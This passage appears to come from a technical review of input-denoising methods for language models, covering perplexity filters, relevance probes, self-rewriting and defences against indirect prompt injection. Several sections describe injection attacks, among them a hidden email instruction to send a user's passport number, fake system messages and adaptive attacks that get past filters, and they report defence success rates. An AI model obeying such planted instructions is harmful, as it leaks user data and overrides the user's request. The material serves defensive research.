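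Similar problems affect comparisons of methods for managing long chats. According to *DYCP* (2026), several earlier studies used models limited to about 4,000 tokens, although a third of one conversation in LoCoMo, a standard test set, is longer than that, so the "full history" in such a comparison would have to be incomplete. *DYCP* selects the parts of a conversation relevant to the latest question, and the researchers tested it on models that can read every conversation whole. On LoCoMo, it raised GPT-4o's answer score from 75.1 to 83.3 while reducing the history to about a fifth of its length. GPT-4.1, a newer model, scored 92.1 with the full history and 91.5 with the reduced one, so the selection saved time and tokens but did not improve its answers.

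Even when the whole input fits in the context window, a shorter one may be easier for the model to use. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Liu recommends a control that replaces the noise with neutral, visible text at the same positions. If the model does as well with neutral text as with no added text, the content of the noise caused the damage. The type of filler can affect the result. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Du and colleagues found that 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered Claude 3.5's MMLU score by 67.6 points and GPT-4o's by 1.0.

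### Percentile thresholds for retrieved text

*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the percentile idea to current language models that answer questions from retrieved text. It sets the threshold using snippets that a model had labelled as relevant to a question, so that the filter keeps a chosen share of relevant snippets on average. Its scores compare each snippet with the question, which RMD does not do.

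With the threshold set to keep 95% of the relevant snippets, a filter based on text similarity removed 22% of the retrieved text and raised the answer score from 0.69 to 0.72. With the threshold set to keep 80%, it removed 53% of the text, and the answer score was 0.68, not significantly different from the score without filtering. A fixed similarity cutoff was much less predictable. One such cutoff kept 76% of the relevant snippets on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between questions. Using a percentile to set the threshold for a target share guarantees that share only on average, so it can also remove more relevant snippets than intended on a particular question.

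A filter with this kind of guarantee may still remove very little. Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, tested a chat assistant that summarizes old conversations and retrieves original passages when a question needs them. They scored passages with BM25, a measure of word overlap with the question, and set the cutoff to keep about 90% of the passages that had individually corrected a wrong answer. The filter changed one of 75 prompts and cut input tokens by 0.1%.

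The filter did so little partly because a few useful passages had very low scores. The cutoff had to be low enough to keep most of those, so it let through 92% of all passages. Nearly all of the remaining 8% were already excluded by the context window, which limits how much text the model can read at once. When Knight and colleagues recalculated the prompts for a window large enough to hold everything, the same cutoff saved 7.3%.

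The lowest-scoring useful passages thus matter more for such a filter than its AUROC. For a noise filter with the 99th-percentile rule, the highest-scoring 1% of clean sentences matter in the same way. If the scores of clean text and noise followed bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.90, that threshold would catch only 30% of the noise. Real score distributions have other shapes, so recall has to be measured.

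Knight and colleagues also set the cutoff using useless passages, so that only a chosen share of them got through. This limits how much useless text reaches the model, but not how much useful text the filter discards. Allowing 10% through nearly halved the input, and correct answers fell from 50 of 75 to 39 or 40 (one grade was unresolved). Allowing 20% through cut the input by 26% and gave 52 correct answers. Compared with no filter, five answers were gained and three lost, a difference well within chance. *DYCP* similarly reports that answer quality rose with the share of relevant text kept, even when some irrelevant text was kept too. This is consistent with the summarization experiments, where precision was important, because a filter that deletes with high precision loses little useful text.

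### Testing a filter on one's own data

1. Collect clean documents from the intended use and divide them into separate sets for fitting the score, setting the threshold and testing. Real noisy documents with corrected versions make the best test. If none exist, insert several kinds of noise at realistic levels. Report documents that exceed the model's input limit separately.

2. Before generating any output, check how many inputs the filter changes. In a retrieval system, also check whether the deleted passages would have reached the model. If they would not, filtering cannot affect the answer, and there is no need to pay for more runs.

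3. Run the model on four versions of each test document: clean, noisy, noisy after filtering, and clean after filtering. For long insertions, add a version with neutral text of the same length in place of the noise.

4. Compare the versions document by document, and average several outputs for each if the model's answers vary. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much this helps. On a test of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for a statistically significant result if the analysis ignores which problems each one solved. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. If several questions concern the same document, they are not independent, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the standard error in that case.

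5. Report the recovery fraction together with the points lost to noise and the change on clean documents. Count improved and worsened outputs separately, since a small average change can hide many of both.

6. Read a sample of the deleted sentences from each type of document. Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, used a language model to delete filler from meeting transcripts before training, and asked two people to check 500 of its decisions. The deletions were mostly sound for conversations but excessive for European Parliament debates. As a safeguard, their system always kept lines that contained a digit, a word signalling a decision or action, or at least twelve content words.

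7. If the test leads to a different threshold, measure the result again on documents that played no part in the choice. Knight and colleagues compared 60 policies on the same 75 questions and warn that the best of them may owe its lead to chance.

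## Finding gibberish and planted text by its improbability

Relative Mahalanobis distance needs a model's hidden states and two fitted Gaussians. Some filters need only the probabilities that a small language model gives to each token, or just the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Most of the research on these filters comes from computer security. Attackers can use automatic search to find strings of odd tokens that make a model ignore its rules, and those strings look much like corrupted text. A security filter can reject the whole prompt, but a noise filter has to find the damaged part and delete it.

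### Averaging over the whole prompt or over short windows

The simplest filter calculates the perplexity of the whole prompt and flags the prompt if the result is above a threshold. This works badly for long prompts because perplexity depends on the average surprise, −log p, across all tokens. If the tokens of ordinary text have an average surprise of 3, adding 20 tokens of gibberish with an average surprise of 12 raises the average of a long prompt only slightly.

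| Text scored | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 3 | 20 |
| 50-token prompt, 20 tokens of gibberish | 6.6 | 735 |
| 500-token prompt, 20 tokens of gibberish | 3.36 | 29 |
| 20-token window, half gibberish | 7.5 | 1,808 |
| 20-token window, all gibberish | 12 | about 163,000 |

The gibberish is obvious in the short prompt, but it raises the long prompt's perplexity only from 20 to 29. A clean prompt on an unfamiliar subject could easily score higher.

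Windowed perplexity solves this by averaging over short stretches, for example 20 tokens, and using the highest result. Even a window that covers only half of the gibberish stands out, and its position shows roughly what to delete. But an average over 20 tokens varies more by chance than an average over 500, and a 500-token prompt has 481 overlapping windows, any of which can cause a false alarm. The threshold therefore has to be higher than for whole prompts.

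### Labelling each token

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, label every token as ordinary text (c = 0) or gibberish (c = 1). They compare two probabilities for each token: p₀, which a language model gives it after the preceding text, and p₁, its probability if someone had picked it at random from all printable tokens. The method chooses the labels that minimize

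Σ −[(1 − cᵢ) log p₀,ᵢ + cᵢ log p₁,ᵢ] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ.

The first sum measures how badly the labels fit the tokens. The second adds a penalty of λ every time the label changes, because gibberish usually comes in unbroken stretches. The third makes the gibberish label more or less likely to be chosen overall. By default, λ is 20 and μ is −1.

With 50,000 printable tokens, −log p₁ is 10.8, so the penalty for labelling a token as gibberish is 10.8 − 1 = 9.8. The penalty for labelling it as ordinary is its surprise. For a rare surname with a surprise of 15, the gibberish label would lower the penalty by 5.2, but the two label changes would add 40, so the surname keeps the ordinary label. For the 20 tokens of gibberish in the example above, the gibberish label lowers the penalty by about 44, which is more than the 40 added by the two changes. A common word in the middle of the gibberish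 gets the same label as its neighbours, because switching back and forth would add more to the penalty than it removed.

A prompt of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible labellings, but the penalty involves only neighbouring tokens, so one forward pass and one backward pass are enough to find the best labelling. Hu and colleagues exclude the first token, which always looks surprising because no text comes before it. They also describe a version that gives each token a probability of being gibberish instead of a yes-or-no label.

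The tests of both versions used 107 requests followed by gibberish from one attack program and 107 requests without it. The smallest GPT-2 model, which runs without a graphics processor, was enough to distinguish every prompt with gibberish from those without. In flagging individual tokens, the yes-or-no version had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.89, so about a tenth of the tokens it flagged belonged to the request. Tuned settings raised precision to 0.99 and lowered recall to 0.96. With Llama 2 13B, precision and recall were both close to 1.

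The test was fairly easy because the clean prompts were natural-language requests and the same program generated all the gibberish. Hu and colleagues caution that gibberish generated in other ways may require a different method. They also did not test how well a model answers after the flagged tokens are removed, so it is unknown how much of the lost performance removal restores.

### The perplexity test on Gemini

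Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter against a mixture of gibberish and fluent text. In the scenario in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a user asks Gemini to summarize emails, and one email contains hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. This is an indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive in material the model retrieves. The filter scored only the retrieved email, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless emails.

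The team generated the attack texts in three ways. One added random-looking tokens, and the filter detected 75% of those texts in the Gemini 1.5 Flash test and 68.75% in the Gemini 1.5 Pro test. The other two produced ordinary sentences, and the filter detected none of them in either test. The samples were probably small, since 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16. If that was the sample, the true rate could be from about 44% to 86%. The team got the best results with a 20-token window, which detected 81% of the gibberish with no false alarms and 90.5% with a 1% false alarm rate.

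With the filter running on Gemini 2.0, the team found that the most successful attack text with random tokens worked 97.8% of the time, and the most successful fluent one worked 99.8% of the time. This is compatible with the detection rates for Gemini 1.5, because a filter that detects three quarters of attack texts still misses a quarter, and an attacker needs only one that gets through. For accidental noise, the detection rate is more relevant than the success rate of the best attack, because nobody is choosing text that gets past the filter.

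The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to emails. The team expects more false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics but gives no rates for them. It also doubts that one threshold and window size would suit every subject. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that harmless technical documentation, specialist jargon and multilingual text can also have high perplexity. An operator who handles several of these types of text could set a percentile threshold for each.

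Perplexity also has trouble with repetitive noise, such as the emoji that Krishna and colleagues' GPT-2 baseline barely detected.

### Counting characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) scores text by its average number of characters per token, which requires no language model. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text. Common words end up as single tokens, but the tokenizer splits strings that rarely or never occurred in that collection into short pieces.

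In one example, a 613-character English passage takes up 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher replaces every letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, the same passage takes up 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter's threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so it flags the enciphered passage and accepts the original.

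Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways: with the letter-shifting cipher, in reverse, in binary, in Base64 (a code that represents data as letters and digits), and with letters replaced by similar-looking numbers or symbols. With one threshold for each of four tokenizers, the filter classified 99.7% to 99.9% of all the prompts correctly. But five sixths of the prompts were encoded, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms. An accuracy of 99.8% would mean about 240 errors, and if all of them were false alarms, the filter would have flagged 1.2% of the ordinary prompts.

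The score works on strings as short as about three tokens, so a sliding window can locate an encoded passage inside ordinary text. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with a five-token window but do not measure its accuracy on mixed prompts. For comparison, they also tested perplexity scores from three small models, which alone did not clearly separate ordinary from encoded prompts.

The filter fails on Chinese and Arabic, because ordinary text in those languages also has few characters per token. To recognize such text, the researchers also run GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. When they decode those tokens one at a time, each produces at least one character, so the decoded pieces are longer in total than the original. For example, the three characters 你好吗 become six tokens. For English text and the five encodings, the decoded pieces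 have the same total length as the original.

This check takes little compute, so it can be a first check for encoded attachments or damaged files accidentally included in a document. It is less suitable for misspelt words, which also split into shorter tokens but need correcting rather than deleting. Web addresses and product codes probably score low too, whether or not the task needs them.

### Planted instructions in ordinary language

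A fluent instruction, such as a request to forward an email, is not improbable, so the Gemini filter missed it. Defences against such text try to detect instructions in places that should contain only information.

A list of phrases may be enough to catch unwanted text if its wording is predictable. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write training data in the form of questions and answers about documents. Some documents contained refusal templates, blocks of policy text or fake system messages, which can appear by accident or by design. Without a filter, the models obeyed these passages 88% of the time on average. A filter based on keywords and text patterns reduced this to 13% and kept nearly all of the clean text.

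A language model can find less predictable wording. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an unmodified guard model to check retrieved data for an injected instruction and copy out any it finds. Because the copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, a program searches the data for the same words in the same order, with any characters between them, and deletes the match. The main model then reads the remaining text.

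They tested this on AgentDojo, a set of 629 attacks on agents that handle tasks such as banking and travel. GPT-4.1 was the agent throughout, and an attack counted as successful if any of four phrasings worked.

| Guard | Clean data flagged | Planted text missed | User tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
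| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 76.4% | 0.1% |

GPT-4.1 was vulnerable to planted instructions as an agent but missed almost none as a guard, so recognizing them seems easier than ignoring them while doing another task. With GPT-3.5 as the guard, the agent completed fewer tasks than with no guard, probably because the filter deleted information the agent needed. GPT-3.5 also could not interpret the term "prompt injection", and it missed 60.2% of the planted text before the team added a definition.

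Small guard models did badly. Qwen3-0.6B flagged 62.6% of clean data and, with reasoning turned on, missed 75.7% of the planted text. Qwen3-32B made almost no errors of either kind.

### Using attention to find the instruction

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tells an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B to do anything the document asks, lets it generate a single token, and records how much attention that token gives to each token of the document. An instruction in the document should receive a lot of attention, because the model is about to follow it.

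The program averages the attention over the heads in each layer and takes the highest layer's value for each token. It then smooths these values along the text, merges nearby peaks, and deletes the strongest group if it is above a threshold. It repeats this up to five times in case there are several planted instructions. The main model, which can be a different one, receives only the cleaned document.

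Replacing the instruction with the user's own question lowered the score on clean documents from 0.59 to 0.42 in one test, because the model also attended to the passages that contained the answer, and the program deleted them.

The next table shows results for documents of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, with Llama-3.1-8B also used as the main model. The planted text combined several common phrasings. The scores have only two decimal places, so the recovery fractions are approximate.

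| Task | Clean | With planted text | After deletion | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a research paper | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 94% |
| Questions across several documents | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Summaries of government reports | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 100% |
| Summaries of several news articles | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 100% |
| Code completion | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 81% |
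| Finding the right paragraph | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 94% |

These fractions are much higher than the 57% average for noisy summarization inputs, although the filter's average precision was only 0.80 and its recall 0.90. The planted text was a tiny part of each document, so the filter's mistakes did little harm. At this precision and recall, the filter would delete 45 tokens of a 50-token instruction planted in a 10,000-token document, along with about 11 clean tokens. Code completion recovered least, which the researchers suspect is because it is more sensitive to a few missing tokens. The filter removed an average of 0.81 tokens from documents with no planted text.

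Stronger main models sometimes needed less help. Planted text almost never worked on GPT-5 in questions that spanned several documents, but it lowered the model's code-completion score to 0.24. Deletion raised that score to 0.73, close to the score of 0.75 on clean inputs.

PromptArmor did much worse on these long documents than on AgentDojo. In the team's own implementation, with GPT-4o as the guard, it lowered the attacks' average success rate only from 74% to 56%. *PromptLocate* (2025), which splits a document into segments and uses a specially trained detector to find the planted ones, stopped nearly all the attacks but also deleted a lot of clean text. On clean documents, the score for finding the right paragraph fell from 1.00 to 0.27. PromptLocate also took more than ten minutes per document on average, compared with about 1.8 seconds for PISanitizer's cleaning.

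Filters can also take the user's request into account. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) removes sentences that are incompatible with the request, and uses the links between neighbouring sentences to find the whole planted passage. To avoid cleaning every input, *CausalArmor* cleans the text only when an agent's proposed action depends mainly on a piece of untrusted text rather than on the user's request.

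### Tests against attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look safer than it is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that two simple filters, one on what an agent sends to its tools and one on what the tools return, together allowed either no successful attacks or the lowest rate of them on four public tests. Its title raises the question of whether the field needs stronger tests. In an adaptive test, the attacker can revise the text in response to the defence.

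The papers on both deletion methods report such tests. Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor with a program that generates new attacks from feedback, and 0.3% of those attacks succeeded. Six adaptive attacks on PISanitizer succeeded at most 4% of the time.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the PISanitizer team, tested eight defences, including PISanitizer and PromptArmor. Defences could do well on some tasks and fail on others, and a new adaptive attack got past many of them. The planted tasks fit their surroundings, for example as product recommendations or fake error messages, whereas older tests often use planted tasks unrelated to the document. Near-zero error rates on one test are therefore weak evidence that a deletion filter is secure, although the filter may still be useful against leftover instructions that nobody is trying to hide.

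Checks on the model's actions and responses have resisted attacks better. In the Gemini tests, a classifier compared the model's proposed action with the user's request, without reading the retrieved text, and adaptive attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. The classifier would be less reliable when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, such as forwarding emails to a different address. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences for protecting secret information against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary program code that checked the finished response allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

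Neither kind of defence helps much when the planted text contains no instruction. *PIArena* includes cases where the attacker wants a wrong answer to the user's own question and can get it by putting a false statement in the document. Such a statement can be fluent, relevant and similar in form to a true one, so detecting it requires checking the facts.

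## Having the model clean its own input

A language model can also rewrite its own input before answering, taking the question into account. This requires no threshold, collection of in-domain text or access to hidden states. However, the model has to read the distracting text to remove it, so an easily distracted model may also be distracted while rewriting.

### Rewriting the input before answering

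System 2 Attention, which Weston and Sukhbaatar proposed in 2023, takes two calls to the same model. In the first call, the model turns the input x into a cleaned version x′. In the second, it answers from x′ and never sees x:

x′ = LLM(cleaning instructions, x)

y = LLM(x′)

The name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Ordinary attention corresponds to System 1, and the rewriting step to System 2.

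The main test used 200 trivia questions to which the researchers had added a user's opinion. In one, the user asks which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar and guesses Johnny Depp. LLaMA-2-70B-chat agreed and made up a history of Depp's time in the band. When the model first rewrote the input without the guess, it correctly answered Keanu Reeves.

The cleaning prompt instructs the model to write the context and the question under separate headings, because some models otherwise copied the context and omitted the question. The table compares this method with some alternatives. The recovery fractions are calculated from the accuracies.

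| What the model answers from | Correct answers | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Question with opinion | 62.8% | – |
| The same, with an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% | 46% |
| Original input and rewritten version together | 74.5% | 61% |
| Rewritten version only | 80.3% | 91% |
| Oracle: question without opinion | 82.0% | 100% |

In this test, keeping the original input next to the rewritten one removed a third of the gain, because the opinion could still influence the answer. Keeping the original does let the model find anything the rewriting lost, but Weston and Sukhbaatar conclude that the model must not be able to attend to the irrelevant text at all. If each score is based on 200 answers, its standard error is about 3 points, so the gap between rewriting and the oracle could easily be chance, and the loss from keeping the original is also uncertain.

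A user's opinion can be useful information, because users are sometimes right. With only the instruction to avoid bias, the model was correct 92% of the time when the user suggested the right answer and 38% of the time when the user suggested a wrong one. Rewriting the input to remove the opinion brought accuracy close to the oracle's 82% in both cases. If a fraction q of users' suggestions were right, the instruction alone would score about 38 + 54q percent, so it would be more accurate than rewriting once q passed roughly 80%.

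Rewriting can also remove more than the added noise. In a second test, the model commented on an argument that the user claimed to like, dislike or have written. GPT-4 rated the sentiment S of each comment from −5 to 5, and the objectivity score was 5 − |S|. The average score was 2.23 with the user's remark, 3.0 without it and 3.82 after rewriting, which gives a recovery fraction of about 2. The fraction probably exceeds 1 because the rewriting also toned down the argument itself. A neutral comment is not necessarily a better one, so a fraction far above 1 is a reason to check what the rewriting removed.

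For school arithmetic problems with one irrelevant sentence, such as the one about Max's books, the model was asked for the relevant text instead of the unbiased text. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3% when the irrelevant sentence was on the same topic as the problem, and by about 12 points when it was random. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences, without any rewriting, did not consistently improve accuracy.

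The main drawback is that the model has to write out everything it keeps. If 500 tokens of a 10,000-token document are noise, the model generates 9,500 tokens before it starts answering. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest having the model list only the parts to leave out, which would take about 500 tokens here. That would also help with copying errors, since they noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off the end of a long text.

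Other researchers have put similar steps into longer prompts. In *R³ Prompting*, Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-turbo review a problem, rephrase it and then solve it, using each response as a hint for the next. Accuracy on five noisy reasoning tasks was on average 3.7% higher than with the best competing prompt. Song and Tavanapong added irrelevant text to maths word problems and found that ChatGPT's accuracy fell by more than 12% on average with each of four established prompting methods, but by about 1.9% with their own method, NRP.

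### Correcting damaged words

Unlike deletion, rewriting can also repair substitutive noise. Agrawal and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, using six instructions for each of three classification tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a film review is positive.

The team damaged each instruction with two attack programs, one that misspells words and one that replaces them with supposed synonyms. Both searched for the changes that lowered accuracy most. In one example, the second program changed "the given pair of sentences" to "the made coupling of condemns", apparently because it used a synonym for the legal sense of "sentences".

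In self-denoising, the model receives the damaged instruction, three worked examples of repairs, and a list of words it must not change, such as the labels "positive" and "negative". It returns the repaired instruction. The iterated version feeds the result back in until it stops changing or reaches five rounds.

Perplexity smoothing repairs the instruction without using the model that receives it. It ranks the words of the instruction by how much the perplexity changes when each one is deleted, then masks the top ten in turn. For each masked word, DistilRoBERTa, a small fill-in-the-blank model, generates five replacements. The method keeps the five versions of the instruction with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2 before masking the next word.

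The researchers measured the damage as a performance drop rate:

drop = 1 − (accuracy with damaged instruction / accuracy with clean instruction).

If the repair step does not change accuracy on clean instructions, the percentage by which it reduces this drop equals the recovery fraction. That condition nearly holds here, since average accuracy on clean instructions was 80.1% without self-denoising and 80.0% with it.

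| Method | Drop, replaced words | Drop, misspelt words | Average reduction in drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% | – |
| Perplexity smoothing | 18.2% | 11.0% | −16.3% |
| Vote over five repaired versions | 13.0% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| Training the model to treat damaged and clean text alike | 11.3% | 5.3% | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising | 13.0% | 1.6% | 41.7% |
| Self-denoising, iterated | 12.5% | 1.5% | 44.3% |
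| Fine-tuned denoiser, iterated | 7.2% | 3.0% | 59.2% |

The 41.7% average combines two very different results. Self-denoising removed 79% of the drop from misspellings but only 25% of the drop from replaced words. A misspelling usually leaves enough letters to identify the word, while a wrong but correctly spelt word may give no clue to the original. Fine-tuning more than doubled the improvement on replaced words but made the model somewhat worse at repairing misspellings, perhaps because the training examples contained few misspellings.

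Perplexity smoothing made both kinds of damage worse. The most probable wording is often not what the writer meant, and minimizing perplexity alone does nothing to preserve the meaning. But perplexity smoothing used two small, old models and was compared against Llama 3, so it might still be useful with a stronger model proposing the words.

Agrawal and colleagues damaged only the instructions, not the texts to be classified. Repairing an instruction takes little compute, because an operator can correct it once and reuse it for thousands of inputs. Repairing the inputs takes at least one extra model call per input, and gives the model more chances to introduce errors by changing names, quotations and figures that were right.

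*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for classifying damaged text. The method makes many copies of the text, masks random words in each, has the model fill in the blanks, classifies every completed copy and takes the most common label. It works without locating the damaged words, because random masking covers some of them in most copies. When more than 60% of the words are masked, the method deletes the masks instead of having the model fill them in, since guessing that many words would change the meaning.

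On film reviews, a misspelling attack lowered the accuracy of Alpaca, an early open chat model, from 89% to 52%. Accuracy under attack was 64.5% with self-denoised smoothing and 52.5% with masking but no refilling. On news topics, accuracy under attack was 58.5% without a defence, 70% with self-denoised smoothing and 58% with masking alone. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the refilling. The attack program adapted to each defence, which makes this a harder test than accidental typing errors would be. The method is slow because the model has to refill and classify every copy.

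Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Noise*, combined several kinds of noise in school maths problems to imitate how real users write. The noise harmed open models such as Llama and Qwen, while closed models were more robust. The researchers then had models refine each problem before solving it, by dropping irrelevant details and reorganizing the key points. This improved results by 2% to 12% with prompting alone, 4% to 13% after supervised fine-tuning, and 3% to 25% after reinforcement learning. Prompting can therefore improve results without retraining, though the largest gain from reinforcement learning was about twice the largest gain from prompting.

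Zhang and colleagues describe refinement as reducing the entropy of the problem before solving it. But a rewritten problem cannot contain information about the answer that was missing from both the original and the model's knowledge. Rewriting helps only when the model was using the original badly, and it can lose information.

### Dropping passages after thirteen layers

A model may be able to tell that a passage is irrelevant well before it writes anything. Early Noise Dropping, the method that Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *END*, propose, uses this to avoid most of the cost of rewriting. It has three steps:

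1. Split the input into chunks, add the question after each chunk, and run all of them separately through the model's first 13 layers.
2. Give each chunk a score with a linear probe, a logistic regression that reads the hidden-state vector of the chunk's last token.
3. Keep the 30% of chunks with the highest scores, join them together, and run the complete model on the result.

The language model stays frozen, but the probe is fitted to labelled data. Jin and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each dataset, with passages marked as containing the answer or not. An operator without such labels could use a probe fitted for another task. A probe fitted on one question-answering dataset and used on another kept the passage containing the answer for about 90% of questions, though the results were somewhat unstable.

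Several checks suggest that the probe detects relevance to the question. Without the question, recall fell to between 0.25 and 0.36, about the same as keeping 30% of the chunks at random. Probes on models with random weights did much worse than probes on trained models. Asking the model whether a chunk was relevant made the probe's scores only slightly more accurate. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the probe worked best at layers 10 to 15, about the same layers as in the 32-layer version.

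The team built a test called NoisyRetrieval to control how confusing the noise was. A typical question asks for Jack's password to his green wooden Benz phone. One passage contains the password, and twelve others contain distractors that match the description in zero to four of its five attributes. At the hardest level, a distractor might give the password to Jack's green wooden Benz laptop. With about 4,000 tokens of input, Llama-3-8B answered every question correctly when no attributes matched, 54% when three did, and 8% when four did. When two attributes matched, doubling the input length with random text lowered accuracy from 91% to 71%.

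The next table compares Early Noise Dropping with two alternatives. One gives the model every passage, and the other asks the model which passages contain the answer and keeps only those. The NoisyRetrieval figures are accuracies at the hardest level. The others are F1 scores, which here measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Model | Test | All passages | Model asked to choose | Early Noise Dropping |
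|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | NoisyRetrieval, hardest | 7 | 20 | 68 |
| | Natural QA, easy noise | 69.4 | 70.7 | 69.8 |
| | Natural QA, hard noise | 58.2 | 58.7 | 61.5 |
| | Trivia QA | 37.8 | 37.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoisyRetrieval, hardest | 52 | 89 | 79 |
| | Natural QA, easy noise | 70.2 | 60.1 | 67.8 |
| | Natural QA, hard noise | 55.4 | 54.7 | 59.1 |
| | Trivia QA | 35.7 | 36.4 | 36.9 |
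| Mistral-7B | NoisyRetrieval, hardest | 25 | 90 | 78 |
| | Natural QA, easy noise | 61.8 | 48.4 | 57.5 |
| | Natural QA, hard noise | 48.6 | 45.7 | 47.9 |
| | Trivia QA | 35.6 | 37.3 | 37.2 |

Early Noise Dropping makes large gains on NoisyRetrieval, the artificial test. If the perfect scores at the easiest level are taken as the clean score, the recovery fractions at the hardest level are 66% for Llama, 56% for Qwen and 71% for Mistral. On the two tests with real questions, the method beat the full input in only five of nine cases, and the average rose by 0.3 points, from 52.5 to 52.8. The improvement of over 10% that Jin and colleagues report must therefore come mostly from NoisyRetrieval.

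Even on NoisyRetrieval, asking the model to choose worked better for Qwen and Mistral. The probe almost always kept the right passage there (recall 0.99), but keeping 30% of 13 passages also leaves about three distractors. A stricter cutoff would remove more distractors but lose the answer more often.

Mistral's result on Natural QA with easy noise is more puzzling, because the score fell by 4.2 points even though the probe kept the answer in nearly every case. Jin and colleagues suggest that a single metric may not capture everything. Another possibility is that some passages labelled as noise contained helpful background. Asking the model to choose lowered Mistral's score on the same questions by 13.4 points, so its own judgement of what was irrelevant did far more harm than the noise.

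For an input of ten chunks of length L, Jin and colleagues assume that computation grows with the square of the length:

- all passages: (10L)² = 100L²
- model asked to choose, keeping two chunks: (10L)² + (2L)² = 104L²
- Early Noise Dropping: (13/32)(10L)² + (3L)² ≈ 49.6L²

The estimate of 49.6 units against 100 is too high for attention, because attention over ten separate chunks takes 10L² compute per pass, not 100L². But it is too low for the rest of the model's computation, much of which grows in proportion to the number of tokens. That part would take 13/32 of the compute for ten chunks plus all of the compute for three, or about 71 units against 100.

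Early Noise Dropping saved time on Llama-3-8B only with longer inputs. It increased the time from 1.23 to 1.48 seconds at 4,000 tokens, but reduced it from 1.85 to 1.32 seconds at 8,000 tokens and from 6.17 to 3.11 seconds at 32,000. It saved time on Llama-3-70B even at 4,000 tokens, because 13 layers are a smaller share of that model's 80 layers than of the 8B model's total.

### Using gradients to find noise

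*Revisiting Long-Context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity would affect another. The paper includes both a test on a frozen model and a method for training models, but only the test is an inference-time filter.

In the frozen test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to find out where an object had been by combining several facts hidden among irrelevant documents. For each attention head, the researchers multiplied the attention A between two tokens by the size of the gradient of the loss 𝓛 with respect to it:

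score = A × |∂𝓛/∂A|.

The loss is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. A token therefore gets a high score if the model attends to it and that attention affects the answer. The score distinguished relevant from irrelevant text much better than attention alone, which went largely to irrelevant documents even when the model answered correctly.

Tang and colleagues treated tokens with low scores as noise and subtracted the gradient from their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Attention to the important tokens then rose about tenfold, while attention to the irrelevant ones fell slightly. They report no task accuracy for this test, so it is unclear how much the answers improved.

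There are other reasons for caution. Calculating the loss requires the right answer, which wouldn't be available in real use. Subtracting the gradient of a loss is also the standard way to reduce it, so the change may have pushed the input towards the right answer as well as suppressing noise. And the "important" tokens included misleading facts planted to look relevant, so a tenfold rise in attention to that group is not clearly an improvement.

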